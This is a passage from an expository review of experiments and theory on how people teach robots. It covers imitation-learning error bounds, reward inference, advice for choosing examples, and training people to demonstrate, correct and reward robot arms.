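The average loss was close to zero when the person could give the best demonstration on either list (their real options or the robot's list of them) and the robot correctly assumed they could. When the robot wrongly assumed that the person could have given a better demonstration, the average loss was 0.23 points if its list included all the person's real options, and 2.06 points if it left some out. For comparison, reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The median loss was zero in every condition, so a few very large losses drove these averages. In the worst cases, the person's demonstration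 was the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth.

A simple misunderstanding can cause the problem. In another simulation, the person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the trip and considered only routes that finished there, all of which crossed lava. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Because the person seemed to have rejected that route, the robot's estimate of the reward function was badly wrong.

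Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of a longer list of options, and that robots could check the list with the person. A longer list wouldn't help the shopper, because the robot's list was already too long. Checking would help only if the person knows what they overlooked. Teaching owners to steer better would make no difference on its own. The best remedy here combines training with information for the learner. A course could teach owners to look at all the routes before demonstrating and to report any that are closed, and the robot would need a way to take those reports into account.

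### What experts leave out

Educational psychologists use the term *expert blind spot* for the tendency of people who know a subject well to skip what has become obvious to them. An owner who has crossed the courtyard for years may steer round a loose drain cover out of habit and never think to point it out, so the robot sees only a small bend in the route.

The coloured-tile experiment is a poor test of this because its participants had learned the rules by trial and error just before teaching them, which may have helped them notice what a learner needed to be shown. A course for experts could try to put them back in the learner's position, for example by having owners steer the robot using only the view from its camera. It is not known whether this would improve their demonstrations.

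Putting the task into words doesn't fully solve the problem. *Show or Tell?* describes a cooperative teaching game in which the teacher and the learner did not always perceive the same things. These differences harmed explanations more than demonstrations, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. An owner could warn the robot about the drain cover, but the warning is useless if the robot can't detect drain covers. Fixing this error again requires both training to help the expert notice what is missing and a channel through which the learner can receive it.

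### Demonstrations without mistakes

Experts also rarely demonstrate recoveries, because they rarely need to recover. Suppose a robot learns to steer by copying its owner and has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step on the path. If the owner never left the path, the robot has no examples of steering back from the lawn, so after one mistake it might get every later step wrong. In that worst case, it would make about 5 wrong moves on average in a 100-step trip and about 19 in a 200-step trip, because a longer trip makes a first mistake more likely and leaves more steps to get wrong afterward.

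Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result. If a learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited, its extra cost over a task of T steps can be as high as

T²ε

If it errs with probability ε in the situations it gets into itself, the bound is

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, the robot's extra cost over 100 steps is at most 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5, and doubling the length of the trip only doubles it. But if some mistakes are impossible to recover from, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

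To get the second bound, the learner has to practise in situations that result from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger, in which the learner drives, the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space. When the learner only copied a human expert's laps, more laps didn't help, because they were all similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of data. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner that copied it often got stuck right up against obstacles, where the expert had never been.

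More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth from expert demonstrations alone. The learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour, apply the same rule at every step, and train by maximising the probability it gives to the expert's actions. The expert must also act the same way every time in the same situation. If the expert's actions vary at random, quadratic growth can return, which gives demonstrators another reason to be consistent.

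These guarantees require the learner to match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible when choosing between left and right but not when choosing a steering angle. For continuous actions such as steering, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen to learners with simple, smooth behaviour even when small disturbances die away by themselves. When disturbances can grow, no algorithm can rule out this exponential error using ordinary expert demonstrations alone. Plain copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual route.

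One way to spread out the demonstrations is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some of them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that this can prevent errors from compounding exponentially, with no need to consult the expert again. In a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as more complicated methods such as DAgger.

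Training the person could fix this problem, but telling the learner that its teacher is an expert would not, because the demonstrations would still lack the same situations. A course could teach owners to place the robot on the lawn, facing the wrong way, and then steer it back to the path. They should start recording only once the robot is on the grass, or it will learn to drive onto the grass. DAgger and added noise achieve something similar without a course, although DAgger requires people to judge the right steering for a robot they aren't controlling, which may take practice.

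### Flaws that help the learner

Perfect behaviour can also be uninformative because it looks the same whatever the person wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging between two cars. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cares less merges normally. A robot had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Watching the far-sighted driver gave it 0.006 bits of information, while watching the most short-sighted one gave it about one bit, enough to halve the number of possibilities.

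In small random tasks, Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism and overestimating one's control over events. Seven made demonstrations more informative than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength.

This worked only when the robot's model of the person included the flaw. When the model treated an irrational person as roughly rational, the robot could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstration. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the small reward must be almost as good as the large one. In many cases, a robot whose model included the type of flaw, but not its exact strength, still did better than one that assumed rationality.

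Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate. The robot would also have to account for this training, because otherwise it could learn the wrong reward function from the demonstrations. That makes the approach riskier than teaching the detours over safe tiles, which helped even an algorithm that didn't account for them. All the demonstrators in these simulations were programs, and it is unclear whether people could imitate a particular flaw consistently enough for a robot to rely on it.

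### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No robot will have a perfect model of its owner, so the size of the resulting errors matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, for tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in a model of people can still cause a very large error in the inferred reward function. However, the proof relies on a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and real people are unlikely to do that.

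They then prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

The model's error is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from people's real ones. Suppose an owner takes the path 88% of the time. If the model predicts 80%, the divergence is 0.023. If it predicts 84%, the divergence is 0.006, so halving the gap divides the bound by about 3.5.

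The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. The assumption often holds, but Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task where it fails, so the bound doesn't apply there.

The researchers also used data from ten people who played a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-perfect play would be wrong about where they were trying to land. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as its model of the players became more realistic. The test was fairly easy because the robot had to infer only one number, and the "players" it observed were a program trained to imitate all ten people together.

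A smaller bound reduces how wrong the robot can be at worst, but it doesn't guarantee that every improvement in the model makes the robot more accurate. The results are therefore consistent with the case of the nine robot owners, where the better predictor was worse at inferring goals. The bound also applies whether a company reduces the mismatch by adjusting the model to fit the owners or by training owners to behave more as the model assumes.

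## Experiments on helping people choose examples

Some lessons from the theory of teaching, such as "change everything that doesn't matter", can be stated in a few words. Several researchers have given people this kind of advice and compared their teaching with that of people who got none. Others have shown teachers what the learner currently knows, without giving them advice.

### Step-by-step instructions

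The angry cartoon face described earlier comes from the first of four online experiments by Cakmak and Thomaz. They asked 160 people to teach a virtual robot to recognise a type of face, so that it could deliver medicine to the right people on another planet. Participants built faces by clicking on features. The program highlighted the features that mattered and labelled every face correctly, so participants only had to choose which faces to show. They could also test the robot on any face, and it answered "Not sure" unless every remaining possible rule gave the same answer.

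Half of the participants got no advice, but they knew that whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples would earn extra money. The other half got written steps for the optimal procedure described earlier, such as "change all properties that don't matter for angry face to the opposite value".

Of the 80 people without advice, 17 showed enough faces to single out the right rule, and only one did so with the fewest possible examples. Of the 80 with the written steps, 41 singled out the rule, 17 of them with the fewest examples. After seeing as many faces as a perfect teacher would need, robots with guided teachers classified 82% of all faces correctly on average, compared with 39% for the others. ("Not sure" earned no credit.) Guided teachers also spent less time teaching, and their robots were still more accurate at the end.

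Many people without advice changed one feature at a time. Teaching the angry face this way takes 17 examples instead of four, because it takes 14 more angry faces to show that 14 features don't matter. The strategy makes sense with a human pupil, who could lose track if many features changed at once. Another 16 people tested the robot as part of their strategy, for instance showing it a face only when it answered "Not sure". Such examples are informative, but finding them took a long time.

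The written steps were harder to follow than people realised. When asked, 57 of the 80 guided teachers reported no problems, but only 17 had followed the steps perfectly, so at least 40 made mistakes without noticing. Another 14 found the steps hard to carry out, and all of them mentioned the faces that weren't angry, for which they had to restore the original face each time and remember which properties they had already changed. People came closer to the optimum when the faces had eight features instead of 16.

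Cakmak and Thomaz blame limits of memory and attention, and suggest a screen that keeps the earlier faces visible. They also suggest having the teacher show the two angry faces, which most people managed well, and having the robot then ask about the features that hadn't changed, one at a time. The lesson would still take only four faces.

People had struggled with negative examples in an earlier study, Cakmak and Thomaz's *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010). The learner was a robot called Simon, and the concepts were pairs of paper shapes. An "ice cream", for example, was any circle above a yellow triangle. A perfect teacher needs five examples. When 24 people taught a similar concept without advice, only six gave examples that identified it uniquely, and only two changed all the irrelevant features at once.

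Another 20 people taught a virtual version of Simon two concepts. Before the second, the researchers asked half of them to use as few examples and questions as possible, and gave the other half the optimal steps. Over the first five examples, the robot's average classification score was 0.72 for people given the steps and 0.52 for the others. A perfect teacher would have achieved 0.82. But only three of the ten people given the steps singled out the concept, and only one did so in five examples. Eight of the 20 had singled out their first concept without any advice, so the steps sped up teaching without making people more likely to single out the concept.

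The usual mistake was to change the same feature more than once. Someone might replace the yellow triangle with a pink one and then with a green one, although the pink triangle had already shown that the colour matters. Each feature of the cartoon faces has only two forms, so this mistake can't happen with them, which may be one reason the steps worked better there.

### A rule of thumb

Exact steps for choosing examples exist for only a few kinds of concept, so Cakmak and Thomaz also tried a more general rule about borderline cases. In their second face experiment, they told 40 new participants to make the angry faces as different from each other as possible. For the other faces, they gave the advice "Show examples that are almost Angry face."

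People given the rule of thumb taught better than those without advice but worse than those given the steps. The comparison groups came from the first experiment, so the researchers didn't assign people to all three groups at random. The rule describes good examples but doesn't specify how many to show, and participants complained about this. A face with eight relevant features needs eight near misses. If a teacher has ruled out all the irrelevant features but stops after three near misses, 32 rules are still possible. For faces like this, people with the rule of thumb took slightly longer and asked the robot more questions than those without advice.

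The other two experiments used a *nearest-neighbour* learner, which gives each new item the label of the most similar example it has seen. In one, 40 people taught the robot to tell polar bears from other animals by colour, choosing examples from 50 photographs. The 20 who received the borderline rule picked animals in the snow more often than the other 20, and their robots were more accurate after five examples (p = 0.046). The difference in accuracy later disappeared, because there were so few photographs that almost everyone eventually showed the robot enough of them.

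Guided participants also often chose a particular photograph of a panda. To a person, a panda seems similar to a polar bear, but this photograph wasn't a borderline case for a learner that compared only colours. Although the instructions had explained that the robot analysed colours, participants still judged similarity partly in their own way.

In the last experiment, 40 people drew examples with a mouse to teach a program to recognise the Greek letter alpha. The researchers tested the program on letters drawn by 20 other people. The advantage of the borderline rule lasted this time. Teachers guided by the rule finished sooner on average, and their programs were significantly more accurate at the end. This is better evidence for the rule than the polar bear experiment, because people had to invent their examples rather than pick from a short list that could run out.

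But the same advice can mislead a different learner. Suppose the delivery robot has to learn that the paving on the ten-metre strip ends at point 617. The owner follows the advice by showing varied examples of paving, at points 100 and 600, and a near miss on the grass at point 620. A nearest-neighbour learner puts the boundary at 610, halfway between the closest examples of paving and grass. A learner that compares the average positions of paving and grass, 350 and 620, puts the boundary at 485 and wrongly classifies more than a metre of paving as grass. Cakmak and Thomaz acknowledge that each type of learner needs its own guidance, although the same guidance works for many concepts.

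### Choosing demonstrations

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, tested similar advice about demonstrations. They asked 80 people to teach a robot to cross a map. Participants chose only the starting square, and the program drew the best route from there. Half of them were told only to pick the most informative routes. The other half read that such routes show the robot all types of terrain and "demonstrate what path to choose when there are multiple viable alternatives".

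As in the earlier example of the delivery robot's three gates, the best starting points are those where the choice between routes is close.

| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Possible reward functions left, unguided | Left, guided | Left after the best demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
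| Two equally valuable goals | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| One goal worth twice as much | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Across all four tasks, 17 of 40 guided people chose optimal demonstrations, compared with five of 40 without guidance, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With only ten people per group, the individual tasks are less clear. The reduction in possible reward functions was statistically significant only when the dark terrain cost more. (The article's text names the task with two equal goals, but its own p-values contradict this.)

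Even the guided teachers usually left far more possibilities open than necessary. Some assumed that the longest route must be the most informative, and others started too close to the goal or gave too few demonstrations. The phrase "viable alternatives" may be too vague for someone who doesn't know how the robot compares routes.

All these studies of faces, animals, letters and maps gave people a goal that the researchers had already defined. The face experiments even highlighted the features that mattered. The robot's owner would first have to work out what they care about, and advice about near misses doesn't help with that. People also had the instructions in front of them while they taught, and in the online studies each person taught only one concept. The experiments therefore show that people can use good advice, but not that they would remember it a week later or apply it to another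 task.

### Turning experts' habits into prompts

Experienced teachers may have found good habits even when researchers don't know the optimal procedure. In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) watched six experts use a tool for sorting news articles. The teacher labels articles, decides how the tool should pick the next one, and writes lists of keywords that explain the labels. Each expert spent 35 minutes teaching the tool to find articles about films and television, and explained their decisions in an interview a few days later.

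The experts began by searching for articles that belonged to the category, then labelled random ones to get examples that didn't. Once they had a rough classifier, they labelled the articles it was least sure about. When the classifier separated the two groups clearly, they tried to make it fail by looking for likely errors and frequently changing how they searched. The last step was to count how many of its positive predictions on a fresh batch were correct, but only one expert did this, and the others blamed the time limit.

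The researchers turned these habits into on-screen prompts, such as a suggestion to label ten articles the classifier was unsure about. They then asked 24 novices to build a classifier for travel articles in 45 minutes, with or without the prompts. A researcher watching the screen triggered the prompts according to fixed rules, although participants thought the tool did this automatically.

The prompts made little measurable difference. The researchers scored each classifier from 0 to 1. A classifier scored high only if it found most of the travel articles and wrongly selected few others. The median was 0.24 with prompts and 0.22 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Three experts who did the same task had a median of 0.29. Novices with prompts gave lower median ratings for effort and mental demand, which the researchers present as a benefit, but these differences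 weren't significant either.

Wall and colleagues conclude that novices came close to the experts, but all the scores were low, and 45 minutes may have been too short for anyone's skill to show. All the novices had watched about 15 minutes of training videos and passed a quiz before they started. The experiment therefore tested the benefit of adding prompts to this training, and can't show whether the training itself helped.

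### Showing teachers what the learner knows

A learner can show teachers what it has learned and let them decide what to do next, which can prevent simple misunderstandings. In a chair-building task described in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people corrected a robot arm by hand. When a monitor or an augmented-reality headset displayed what the robot had learned, people could always tell which chair leg the robot was working on, and they matched their corrections to that leg.

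*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* tested whether such signals also help people choose examples. In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin with the same shape. Each person first taught the task without signals. The second time, whenever the teacher picked an object, the character moved towards the bin it expected and then found out whether it was right.

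The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner:

- **A learner that started out preferring the nearest bin** learned better with the signals. Teachers saw its mistakes and showed it more objects from the outer ring.
- **A learner with no initial preference** performed about the same, but teachers judged its progress more accurately.
- **A learner that couldn't detect shapes** did worse. Teachers saw that it was failing on the outer ring and kept giving it examples it couldn't use, until they finally realised that it couldn't learn the rule.

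Even in the third case, a teacher who eventually recognises the limit is better off than one who believes the learner has mastered the task.

The researchers then tried the first type of learner on a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. They didn't explain the gaze to the 17 participants, and only nine understood it. Only those nine taught better with the gaze than without it. A one-sentence explanation might have helped, but the experiment didn't test this. In both experiments, everyone taught without the signals first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

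When a robot has several owners, one may not know what another has taught it and may repeat the lesson. In simulations in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, a learner needed about half as many rounds with a teacher who knew exactly what it believed as it did when choosing its own questions. This advantage shrank when four teachers took turns, each unaware of the others' lessons.

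The learner could reduce the loss by sharing either a summary of its beliefs or a statement chosen to correct the teacher's particular misunderstanding. The researchers tested both on 101 people, who took turns with a simulated teacher. The corrective statements produced the best final learner. In the rounds that participants taught, however, these statements helped more than no information but not more than the summary. Those rounds are a better measure of people's teaching, because the simulated teacher had also taught the final learner. A summary of what the robot believes may therefore be enough for its owners.

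### Choosing which number to show

The metric shown to teachers can change what they try to achieve. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a Tetris program with positive and negative feedback over seven days, and included 51 of them in the analysis. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar chart of how many lines the program had cleared in each game, and a third also saw a bar chart of how uncertain the program was about each move.

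The performance chart led people to give about 1.7 times as much feedback as the group that saw only the game, and the uncertainty chart led them to give 3.9 times as much. But the final programs cleared an average of 1,242 lines per game in the performance group, 927 in the group without a chart and 645 in the uncertainty group. Li and colleagues conclude that only the performance chart improved the program. The averages suggest this, but neither chart group's result differed statistically significantly from that of the group without a chart (p = 0.27 for performance and 0.24 for uncertainty).

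The uncertainty chart showed a high bar when the current board was unlike any the program had received feedback on, so any feedback lowered the bar, even if it was wrong. This could explain why the chart did harm. To test this explanation, the researchers took the feedback from people who had seen no chart and added random praise or criticism to a quarter of the moves those people had left unrated. Programs trained on this mixture performed about as badly as those in the uncertainty group. People may therefore have pressed buttons to shrink the bar when they had no opinion about the move.

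A display of what the learner knows works best when it also helps the teacher decide what to do. Previewing the virtual dogs' values didn't raise their teachers' success rate, perhaps because the teachers couldn't tell from the numbers that the dog should first walk away from the door.

### Learning by watching the learner

If watching the learner helps people teach, they might also improve with practice, without any advice. Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues tested this in *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2021) with 800 online workers, who taught a program the boundaries between three coloured regions on a map. They could click on eight points per map, and after each click the program redrew its boundaries and showed its accuracy. After a warm-up, everyone taught 12 different maps, which took about ten minutes. The instructions did not explain how the program learned.

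Half of the participants taught a nearest-neighbour learner. On the first map, they did no better than a simulated teacher that clicked at random. They beat the simulated teacher on every later map when their earlier clicks stayed visible, but not reliably until the seventh map when the clicks disappeared. A nearest-neighbour learner draws the line halfway between neighbouring points of different colours, so a good teacher clicks at equal distances on either side of the true boundary. People can notice this by watching where the line appears, which is easier if they can still see where they clicked.

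The other half taught a *decision tree*, which divides the map using if-then rules. These people did better than random clicking from the start. Seeing their clicks raised their scores too, but it did not help them improve faster, and even then they showed no significant improvement over the 12 maps. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that the link between a click and the resulting rules is less direct than with the nearest-neighbour learner.

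Because every map was new, people who improved had learned something they could apply to new maps, at least with the same algorithm and for ten minutes. They might have learned how the algorithm worked or just become used to the task. Having them teach the other algorithm afterward could have helped separate these explanations, but each person taught only one.

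## Experiments on training people to demonstrate, correct and reward

Besides choosing good examples, an owner teaching a robot has to steer it well when demonstrating and pick the right number when rewarding it. Matthew Howard's group at King's College London has tested whether people can learn these last two skills and whether they retain them after the help ends.

### Watching the robot try something new

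The group's early experiments showed teachers what their demonstrations had achieved. In the maze task described earlier, Sena and Howard asked 30 people with no background in robotics to teach the arm three times: once with no feedback, once with an on-screen map, and once with the map and some rules. After each demonstration, the map showed the path the robot would now take from each of the 140 starting points, in green if it would succeed and red if it would fail. One rule was to give the next demonstration where the map showed the most red.

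The median teaching efficiency (the share of starting points mastered per demonstration) was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the map and 14% with the map and rules. Adding the rules made no significant difference. The paper calls the effect of the map a 180% improvement, but a rise from 7.6% to 13.4% is an increase of 76%. Without the map, most people gave too few demonstrations, and only seven taught the task reasonably well. Everyone who had the map trained a robot that could handle nearly all the starting points.

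Such a map is practical only for simple tasks. In a second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a larger robot arm to take plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Each attempt took the robot about 25 seconds, so watching it try every plant would have taken 40 minutes. The researchers divided the workers into four groups that saw different attempts while teaching. Each worker had three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

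| What teachers saw after a demonstration | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Demonstrations of the wrong plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 4 |
| The robot repeating that demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 0 |
| Attempts at plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 3 |
| Attempts at the four corner plants and one in the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 3 |

Replays helped people notice slips, and nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant. But a replay doesn't show whether a robot that can repeat what it has just seen will also succeed at the other end of the tray, so people in this group kept demonstrating plants the robot could already handle. Teachers who could choose their own tests did little better, probably because they didn't know which tests would be revealing.

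Robots in the group with five fixed tests failed on 827 plants in total, compared with 499 in the group whose teachers saw nothing. The efficiency figures don't show this drawback. If those totals cover all 27 sessions in each group, the failure rates were about 31% and 18%. The teachers who watched the tests chose their demonstrations well but gave too few. They may have run out of time, since watching five attempts takes two minutes, or they may have stopped too soon.

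These experiments also can't show whether anyone became a better teacher. The feedback stayed on in every session, and efficiency did not improve significantly from session to session across the four groups. The group with fixed tests reached 27% efficiency in its last session, while the others stayed below 14%, but nobody checked how its members would teach without the tests.

### A score for informative examples

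Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, took the help away before testing people again. Participants taught a simulated pendulum with a motor to swing back and forth without slowing down. They chose what to demonstrate by picking two moments in the motion, each with an angle and a speed, and the program supplied the correct motor force for both, with a small random error.

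The learner had to estimate two numbers, one for how the force depends on the angle and one for how it depends on the speed. Two examples are just enough for this, as two points are enough to draw a line. If the points are close together, a small error in either one tilts the line a lot, and two similar moments cause the same problem here. The program represents each moment as an arrow and calculates a score from the angle ω between the two arrows. For arrows of length 1,

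score = 100 × |sin ω|

Two identical moments score 0, arrows 30 degrees apart score 50, and arrows at right angles score 100.

Some of the 32 participants saw this score during a single round of teaching. They could adjust their two moments and check the score as often as they liked before submitting. Their choices scored 39 points higher than before, while the comparison group's scored 4 points lower. The robot's errors also fell, but not significantly more than in the comparison group (p = 0.062).

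After the score was removed, the trained group's choices for the same skill were only 3 points better than at the start. But when the group taught a second skill, moving quickly to a position without overshooting, their choices were 35 points better than before training, while the comparison group's had hardly changed. Aoyama and Howard conclude that one guided round can improve teaching across skills.

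It is hard to see how people could transfer a lesson they had not retained. The score depends only on the two moments, so a pair gets the same score for either skill. Chance may explain the contradiction. The retained gain had a standard deviation of 44 points across people, so with about 16 people in the group, an average of 3 is compatible with a true gain from about −20 to +26 points. The study found no evidence of retention, but it was too small to rule out a useful amount.

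### Showing people the correct movement

In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) gave people more practice and more specific feedback. They ran the experiment twice, with 32 people teaching a simulated robot arm and another 32 teaching a real one. The program chose the arm's position, and the person showed which way to push or move it and how far. After each demonstration, people in the training group saw an arrow for the correct action beside the arrow for their own.

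In training, both groups spent eight rounds teaching the arm to reach a point, but the comparison group never saw the correct arrows. Everyone then taught the arm that skill again without the correct arrows, and then taught it a second skill, reaching a line. Both groups watched the robot perform what it had learned, so the experiment measured what the arrows added to practice and observation.

On the simulated arm, the learned skill was 69% closer to the target by the last round of training than before training, and on the real arm it was 88% closer. After the arrows disappeared, the improvement was 51% on the simulated arm and, going by the averages in the paper, about 76% on the real one. For the line, which nobody had trained on, the improvement was 50% on the simulated arm and 77% on the real one. The comparison groups changed little on these later tests, except that those teaching the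 real arm got worse at teaching the line.

The paper's headline improvement of 78.83% is the average of the two results from the last training round, when people were still seeing the correct arrows. They kept an average improvement of about 64%, which is still large.

Early on, people in both groups tended to draw long arrows pointing at the target. The comparison group experimented with the direction but mostly kept the length the same, while the trained group learned to adjust both. On the real arm, the ideal movement was always a fifth of the remaining distance, so from 10 cm away the arm should move 2 cm. The same fraction was ideal for reaching the line, so anyone who had learned to move a fifth of the way could reuse that rule. The experiment therefore tested transfer between very similar tasks.

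### Learning to give the right reward

In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 people learned to score a robot arm's movements. A screen showed the arm's position and a proposed movement, and the person dragged a slider to set the reward. Each lesson for the robot consisted of eight such rewards. Ten people, chosen at random, saw the ideal reward next to their own during training, and the other ten practised without it.

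The researchers derived this guidance in four steps:

1. **Choose a skill with a known reward function.** For reaching a point, the reward is −0.01 × (d² + m²), where d is the distance to the target and m is the length of the movement, both in millimetres. A 20 mm movement that starts 30 mm away therefore earns −0.01 × (900 + 400) = −13.
2. **Count the examples the learner needs.** The robot's algorithm estimates eight weights, which together predict the long-term value of any movement from any position. It needs at least eight rewards to do so.
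3. **Work out how a wrong reward affects the weights.** The algorithm multiplies the list of rewards j by a matrix M, which depends on the examples and on how the robot currently behaves. With M held fixed, if j* is the list of ideal rewards and w* the weights they produce, then ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖M‖ × ‖j − j*‖. Bringing the rewards closer to the ideal ones therefore lowers the limit on the robot's error.
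4. **Display the ideal reward.** The program puts each position and movement into the formula from step 1 and shows the result as a blue bar beside the person's red one.

This mathematics justifies simply showing people the right answer. Researchers can do that only when they already know the reward function, so the training is useful only if people can apply it to tasks where nobody knows the reward function.

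Training had five stages. People first scored equal movements towards the target from equally distant positions, which should all get the same reward. In the next three stages, they saw what happened when only the direction of the movement, only the distance to the target or only the length of the movement changed. In the last stage, they practised on random combinations of the three.

Some of the right answers are surprising. The direction of a movement doesn't affect its reward, because the benefit of moving towards the target comes later, when the robot is closer and loses fewer points. A single large movement that lands exactly on the target gets −100, the lowest reward in the lesson, because the formula penalises large movements to protect the robot. The people who taught virtual dogs praised each step in the right direction, so they would probably have got both answers wrong.

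After training, with the blue bar gone, the trained group's rewards for reaching a point were 83% closer to the ideal than before. The paths their robots took were 89% closer to the ideal path (p = 0.013). The untrained group showed no significant change.

The evidence for transfer is weaker. On reaching a line, a skill people had not trained on, their rewards were 64% closer to the ideal. The paper's abstract also reports a 70% improvement in the robot's learning of this skill, but that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that the robot's path is a poor measure on this task because several different behaviours earn the same total reward. That would not explain why the improvement in total reward was also not significant (p = 0.16), since a robot that took a different, equally good path would still earn the full reward.

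Even the result for the quality of the rewards is less certain than its p-value of about 0.000000005 suggests. The test the researchers used can't produce a p-value below about 0.002 from ten people measured before and after. They must therefore have counted every reward separately, even though eight rewards from the same person are not independent evidence.

Sun and colleagues also trained ten more people to demonstrate the correct movements, using the earlier method with arrows. Robots that learned from these demonstrations were more accurate than robots that learned from trained people's rewards for up to 2.8 seconds when reaching a point and 0.7 seconds when reaching a line. Over longer periods, the robots that learned from rewards did better. Which skill a company should train may therefore depend on how long its robot has to act without help.

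### Why the results on retention differ

| | Aoyama and Howard | Zhu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32 | 32 in each of two experiments | 20 |
| Feedback during training | A score for the choice | The correct movement | The correct reward |
| Guided practice | One round, unlimited attempts | Eight rounds | Five stages |
| Taught another skill before the retention test | Yes | No | Yes |
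| Retained the trained skill | No clear evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Transferred to another skill | Yes, in people's choices | Yes | In people's rewards, but not clearly in the robot's learning |

Sample size probably doesn't explain the different estimates, since the smallest study found strong retention. Teaching another skill in between could have made people forget, but participants in the reward experiment also did this and still improved.

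The kind of feedback is a more likely explanation. A score shows that a choice is poor, but not what is wrong with it. People could move the sliders until the number rose and never understand why, much as the Tetris trainers described earlier seem to have pressed buttons to shrink a bar. The correct movement shows both the direction and the size of a person's mistake. But the studies that showed people the correct answers also gave them more practice, and the tasks differed, so these explanations can't be separated. An experiment could help separate them by giving some people eight rounds with a score and others one round with the correct answer, on the same task.

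All three studies also tested retention only within the same session as the training, and the arrow experiments tested it directly afterwards. An owner who takes a course when the robot arrives may not need to teach it anything new for months.

### Repairing people's corrections

A company that knows what mistakes its owners tend to make could also adjust their feedback instead of training them. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried this with corrections to a simulated car. The car drives itself while a person turns a steering wheel to show what it should be doing, as in the DAgger method described earlier. The car doesn't respond to the wheel, so people can't feel whether they have turned it too far.

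In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021), 34 people corrected 12 prepared drives. A planning program worked out the best route from each point, and a controller converted it into the ideal wheel position at every moment. Compared with this ideal, some people turned the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some turned it too early and others too late.

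Comparing two recordings moment by moment can make a late correction look like a weak one. To separate the two errors, the researchers used *dynamic time warping*, which stretches and squeezes one recording until it lines up with the other. The amount of stretching shows how early or late a person was, and any remaining difference shows whether they turned too far or too little.

The group's system, MIND MELD, assumes that each person makes the same kind of error from one task to the next. It works in three stages:

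1. Many people correct *calibration drives*, for which the ideal wheel positions are available. A neural network learns to predict each person's errors from their wheel movements and a short list of numbers that describes their style.
2. A new person corrects the same drives. Their style starts at the average of everyone before them, and the system adjusts it until the predicted errors match their real ones.
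3. The person teaches the car a new task. For each correction, the network looks at the wheel movements just before and after it, predicts the error and removes it.

If an owner should turn the wheel 20 degrees but turns it 30, a good prediction would be "10 degrees too far", so the car would learn from a correction of 20 degrees.

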